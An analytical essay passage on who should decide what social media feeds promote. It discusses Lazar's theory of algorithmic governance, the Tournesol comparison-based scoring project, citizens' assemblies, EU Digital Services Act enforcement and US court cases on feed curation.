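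Under strict priority, the company applies its most important standard first and uses the others only to break ties. This would protect the doctor, but scores rarely tie, so the lower standards would hardly ever matter. If fairness came first, a tiny gain in fairness would justify burying the guide just before the vote. Lazar borrows John Rawls's principles for sharing out opportunities and wealth, but not Rawls's strict ordering of them. He sees no obvious reason to put speakers' interests before those of audiences, and would consider giving speakers less equal opportunities if audiences gained a lot from it.

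A company could also set minimums. If it required at least 3 points on every standard, it would reject all three items, since each scores 2 on something. Minimums work better for a whole feed than for single items. Of every ten places, the company might reserve two for the coming vote and one for speakers with little reach, and fill the other seven with whatever is best for the user. This leaves most of the feed to Omar, and critics can dispute a number they understand. The danger is that supporters of every good cause will ask for their own minimum until no places are left.

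A sensible policy would probably give strict priority to preventing serious harm to other people, set a few minimums for shared needs, and weight the rest. But supporters of each standard will prefer a combination that favours it, so someone has to decide which combination to use.

### The right to choose

Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that good results aren't enough to justify a choice about what to amplify. A company that ranks posts affects relations between people, such as whether tenants can find each other or a mob can find a doctor. Lazar calls this governing, and holds that anyone who governs must use power for the right ends, follow the right procedures and have the authority to govern.

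Lazar separates authority from the other two requirements by imagining an advanced AI system that runs all public communication well. It serves people's interests, shares the benefits fairly and protects everyone's rights, but we could still ask what entitles it to decide what those interests are. His real-world example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts. Lazar considers many of its rulings reasonable and its procedures excellent, but he thinks it lacks authority because Facebook created it. In his view, authority to govern would have to come from the people being governed, through democratic procedures.

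His procedural requirements apply before, during and after a decision. They suggest four questions to ask about any proposed ranking policy, such as one that reserves two of every ten places for news about local votes.

| Question | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|
| Is it public? | The rule, published before it takes effect, and how the company decides which items qualify |
| Is it reasoned? | The standard behind the rule, the alternatives, and why the company rejected them |
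| Is it contestable? | Outsiders who can examine the rule's effects and get a reply to their objections |
| Is it revisable? | A date for review, and the results that would lead the company to drop the rule |

Publishing the code of a ranking system answers only part of the first question, because the code can show that replies have a weight of 5 without showing why. Contesting a ranking also has to work differently from contesting a ban. Someone who loses an account should be able to appeal, but a platform can't hold a hearing every time a post is ranked ninth instead of third. Lazar therefore wants outsiders to be able to challenge the effects of the whole system on behalf of the community.

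Hardly any platform has the democratic authority he asks for. Until better institutions exist, he allows a company to govern on the grounds that it is competent and there is no alternative, provided it aims at communicative justice and helps bring about proper regulation. This is generous, because every company thinks it is competent. The concession makes good answers to the four questions more important.

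### Users, platforms and editors

The argument for letting users set the standard is that their attention belongs to them and that they don't need to agree with one another. Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million accounts in late 2025, gives users more control than most networks do. Anyone can publish a feed algorithm there, and any user can switch to it, so one user can choose a calm feed while another reads only posts about a single topic.

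People who write about platforms call such add-on algorithms middleware, and Lazar's doubts about collective goods apply to them. He also rejects the idea that users authorise a platform's rules by joining it. Once a network is big enough, someone who leaves in protest loses access to everyone else and changes nothing. He is more hopeful about assistants built on language models, which might run on a person's own phone and coordinate with one another to limit collective harms.

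Platforms have the staff, the data and the ability to act today. In testimony published by France's Assemblée nationale, TikTok told a parliamentary inquiry that it shows users under 18 a separate science, technology, engineering and mathematics feed by default, and that 27% of them in France look at it once a week. Many parents would approve of this use of a platform's power, but the same power lets an owner promote himself. Lazar suggests that this happened at X after its chief executive complained that he was getting too little attention.

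A company's commercial interests also affect the standard it chooses. Lazar compares ranking by engagement to burning fossil fuels, which is profitable only because other people bear much of the cost. He would fine platforms heavily for failing in their public role, but thinks it is more important to change their business model so that profits no longer depend on engagement and tracking.

Editors can offer professional judgment and a stated mission. The BBC's royal charter requires it to inform, educate and entertain, and an outside regulator supervises it. The current charter expires at the end of 2027, which gives the public a chance to debate the BBC's purpose. Lazar suggests online platforms based on this model, with a mandate and some oversight from the state but independence in daily decisions.

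*Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* makes a related proposal, which is to start with small platforms that serve the public and then expand them. The title comes from research on developing countries, where an honest agency inside a corrupt state can become the basis for a better state. The essay concedes that its proposal may not work if the real problem is that a few people own the big platforms.

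Editors' main weakness is that they tend to share a background and blind spots. Smith and Archer criticise news reports on poverty for leaving out poor people, and editors, not recommenders, chose those reports. The cleaner might do no better under editors than she did under engagement ranking.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen largely by lot to hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Everyone has a similar chance of being picked, including people who don't use the platform, and members have time to think about a question that most users would answer quickly. Members wouldn't need to understand neural networks to decide how many places to reserve for local votes.

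In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. The exercise showed that large-scale deliberation is possible, but it gave participants no power, because Meta chose the subject and could ignore their answers.

Lazar warns that platforms could use such events as "participation theatre", controlling both the agenda and what happens afterwards. He also suspects that most people don't want to spend much time governing a platform. That reluctance is a less serious problem for assemblies than for mass votes, since each person serves rarely and can be paid. The risk of theatre is a reason to tie assemblies to an institution that must respond. Ireland's assembly on abortion, with 99 citizens and a chair, reported to parliament in 2017, and voters decided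 the matter in a referendum the next year. A platform could similarly promise, before it knows an assembly's recommendation, to adopt it or publish its reasons for refusing.

### Tournesol's public judgments

Tournesol, a research project based in Switzerland, asks volunteers which YouTube videos an algorithm should recommend widely. As Hoang, Faucon and colleagues explain in *Tournesol* (2021), contributors compare two videos on a slider from 0 (the left-hand video is far better) to 100 (the right-hand video is far better). By default, they judge only which video "should be largely recommended". They can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, including reliability, clarity, whether a video encourages better habits and whether it is relaxing. They can rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3.

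Hoang and colleagues prefer comparisons to star ratings because people use stars differently. If mathematicians are strict and film fans are lenient, a rigorous lecture may get fewer stars for reliability than a sloppy film review.

The project's software then turns the comparisons into scores, using a method that builds on the Bradley–Terry model. In its basic form, the model says

probability of preferring video 1 to video 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score 2 − score 1))

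Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The software starts from the comparisons people made and calculates the scores that best fit them. Tournesol's version also handles slider positions and combines different people's judgments.

It combines them on the principle of "one contributor, one unit force". Each person pulls a video's overall score towards their own score with the same strength, however far apart the two scores are. In the simplest case, the pulls balance at the median. Suppose four people give a video scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a fifth person who wants to promote it gives it 100. The average jumps to 22.4, but the median stays at 3. The median would also be 3 if the fifth person had given an honest 5, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

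Fake accounts could still swing the result, because each one adds another pull. Tournesol's main defence in 2021 was to verify email addresses from domains where creating many accounts seemed difficult, such as certain universities and the World Health Organization, but not Gmail. Hoang and colleagues admit that this "excludes most potential contributors", and they added a system that lets verified people vouch for others.

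Tournesol is tiny compared with YouTube, the platform it is meant to influence. The Firefox version of the extension that puts Tournesol's recommendations on YouTube's home page had 1,707 users in May 2026. According to figures that Hoang and colleagues cite, people watched a billion hours of YouTube a day in 2019, and 70% of that viewing came from recommendations.

Tournesol shows that a platform can ask people directly what its algorithm should promote instead of guessing from their clicks. Its contributors don't represent the public, because they are volunteers and the email rule favours people at institutions. A platform could fix this by paying a random sample of residents to make the same comparisons. It would also need a way for people to challenge the results. A reader's comment on the forum post *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* proposes a button for disputing someone's rating. The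 disputed rating might then count for less until the person who gave it explained it. This would catch careless ratings, but a majority could also use it to suppress unusual ones.

### Legislatures and EU law

Legislatures can act for everyone a feed affects, including people without accounts, and they can compel a company to obey. Lazar calls democratic authorisation the gold standard. But he urges caution because states are the most powerful bodies that public discussion has to hold to account, authoritarian governments could copy any powers that democracies take, and a platform may apply one region's rules to users elsewhere who never voted on them. He therefore wants legislatures to set a broad mandate and keep out of decisions about particular posts.

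The European Union's Digital Services Act comes close to that model. Of its four articles that matter most for ranking, three apply only to very large platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

| Article | Who must comply | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | Explain in plain language the main criteria for recommendations and why some matter more; where there are several options, let users switch easily |
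| 34 | Very large services | Assess, at least once a year, risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, health, children and well-being, among others, including risks from recommender systems |
| 35 | Very large services | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can include changing the recommender system |
| 38 | Very large services | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user |

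None of these articles states what a feed should promote. A newest-first feed would satisfy Article 38, and so would one that showed everybody the same popular videos. The law lists interests that a company must not neglect and leaves the company to choose and defend a standard. On the four questions, Article 27 requires the company to publish its policy and give some reasons for it, and Articles 34 and 35 require it to review the policy each year.

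Enforcement has been slow to address the feed itself. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertisement archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026. A Dutch court dealt with ranking more directly in October 2025, when it ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of a non-profiled feed. Facebook and Instagram had been switching people back to the profiled feed.

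In January 2026 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, opened an investigation into X's chatbot, Grok, and extended an older one to X's recommender. In July the Commission found that Instagram and Facebook broke the Act through addictive features, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). AiSeek's *EU Commission preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of DSA over feed risks* (2026) lists preliminary findings against TikTok over addictive design in February and over the protection of minors in July.

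In the clearest case about ranking, the European Commission objected in November to TikTok's "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's complaint that the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". The complaint challenges the practice of inferring preferences from clicks. TikTok disputes the findings, which are preliminary.

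If the Commission confirms its preliminary findings against TikTok, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. But a fine wouldn't settle how the feed should change. More videos about loneliness may comfort one lonely teenager and make things worse for another. TikTok would have to decide how much comfort to trade for safety, and the Commission would judge whether the result was reasonable.

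Annual assessments can also become routine. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements rather than the ranking of posts, but relies on the same duties. It says the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports on Facebook and Instagram. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points to at least 23,000 sexual images of children that people made with Grok and spread on X. She asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they can't enforce the law here. Ranking is more contested because many people enjoy their feeds, whereas hardly anyone defends such images.

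### US law and the right to curate

American law puts more weight on the danger that the government will dictate what people say. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a company engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed by its own content standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a state may not interfere merely to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

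The majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and has no content standards. A company that promotes civil discussion and says so may therefore have a stronger constitutional defence than one that just predicts clicks, but it may also face more liability. In August 2024 a federal appeals court held, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, that recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so the law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts did not protect the company from a claim over a ten-year-old's death. In February 2025 another appeals court held, in *M.P. v. Meta*, that the law did cover Facebook's algorithm.

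States have since concentrated on children. Laws that New York and California passed in 2024 restrict feeds personalised from a minor's data unless a parent consents. New York's attorney general proposed rules in September 2025, and the law takes effect 180 days after those rules are final. That month, a federal appeals court let California's feed restrictions stand against a general challenge, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. Individual companies could still contest the law as it applied to them. As written, California's law requires platforms to start establishing users' ages in January 2027, instead of acting only when they know a user is a minor.

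These laws restrict a technique and don't tell companies which opinions to promote, so they are easier to defend under *Moody* than the Texas and Florida laws. A government that can't dictate a platform's ranking might also try to choose an owner who will adopt the ranking it wants. *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity* warns that the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding the federal law against TikTok might, if applied broadly, allow extensive government control by forcing or restricting a sale.

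Lazar argues that platforms can't avoid public duties by appealing to their own freedom of expression, because a company that sets the terms on which billions of people communicate is governing them, not merely expressing itself. This argument is persuasive about platforms' moral duties but less so as a reason to let governments enforce them, because an official who could order a feed to be fair could also order it to favor the government. Duties to publish criteria and offer a choice of feeds carry less of that risk than duties to promote particular content.

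### Does disagreement leave only user choice?

Someone might conclude that nobody should set a standard for anyone else and that each person should choose their own feed. Reasonable people disagree about what is good for users, what democracy needs and what speakers deserve. Each standard also benefits different people, and every candidate to choose among them has serious faults.

Disagreement doesn't by itself show that each person's choice should decide. That claim is another bridge premise, and people disagree about it too. It is most attractive when a choice affects only the person who makes it. As Lazar says, users' consent does little to justify harm to people who never consented, such as the doctor.

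Users also change one another's feeds. Most recommenders predict what one person will like partly from what others did, and many people know it. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 users said they had engaged with posts, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. The paper models a platform that learns the majority's tastes well but the minority's badly, so it recommends popular items to people who would prefer niche ones. If enough mainstream users deliberately boost a niche item, the platform starts to detect the minority's tastes and recommends better items to them. If they boost it too much, the platform may misclassify these mainstream users as members of the minority.

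Fedorova and colleagues also simulated a campaign using records from Goodreads, a site for readers. In the simulation, 80% of the users who mainly liked the 30 most popular books added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the niche readers improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Anyone with enough accounts could use the same mechanism to promote a scam. In either case, a person's feed depends partly on other people's choices.

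Because so few people use the controls that platforms offer, user choice also leaves most feeds to whoever sets the default.

A liberal has good replies. People may ignore the controls because the controls are hard to find or do very little, or because they are content with the feed they have. A platform could remove the default by asking every new user to pick one of several feeds, with none selected in advance. Harm to outsiders justifies a rule against publishing a doctor's address, but it doesn't justify a company or a parliament deciding how much politics Omar should read. Mistakes also matter less when power is divided, because users can leave one biased algorithm for any of fifty competitors, while a biased official standard affects everybody and the people who could correct it may benefit from the bias.

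These replies are convincing for the large part of a feed that mainly concerns its reader. They are less convincing for goods that people can only have together, such as the tenants' chance of finding one another. A liberal can accept a small shared minimum for these goods, just as people who disagree about almost everything else accept public notices about elections. Someone would still have to write the menu and set the minimum, and whoever does so should answer the same four questions about both.
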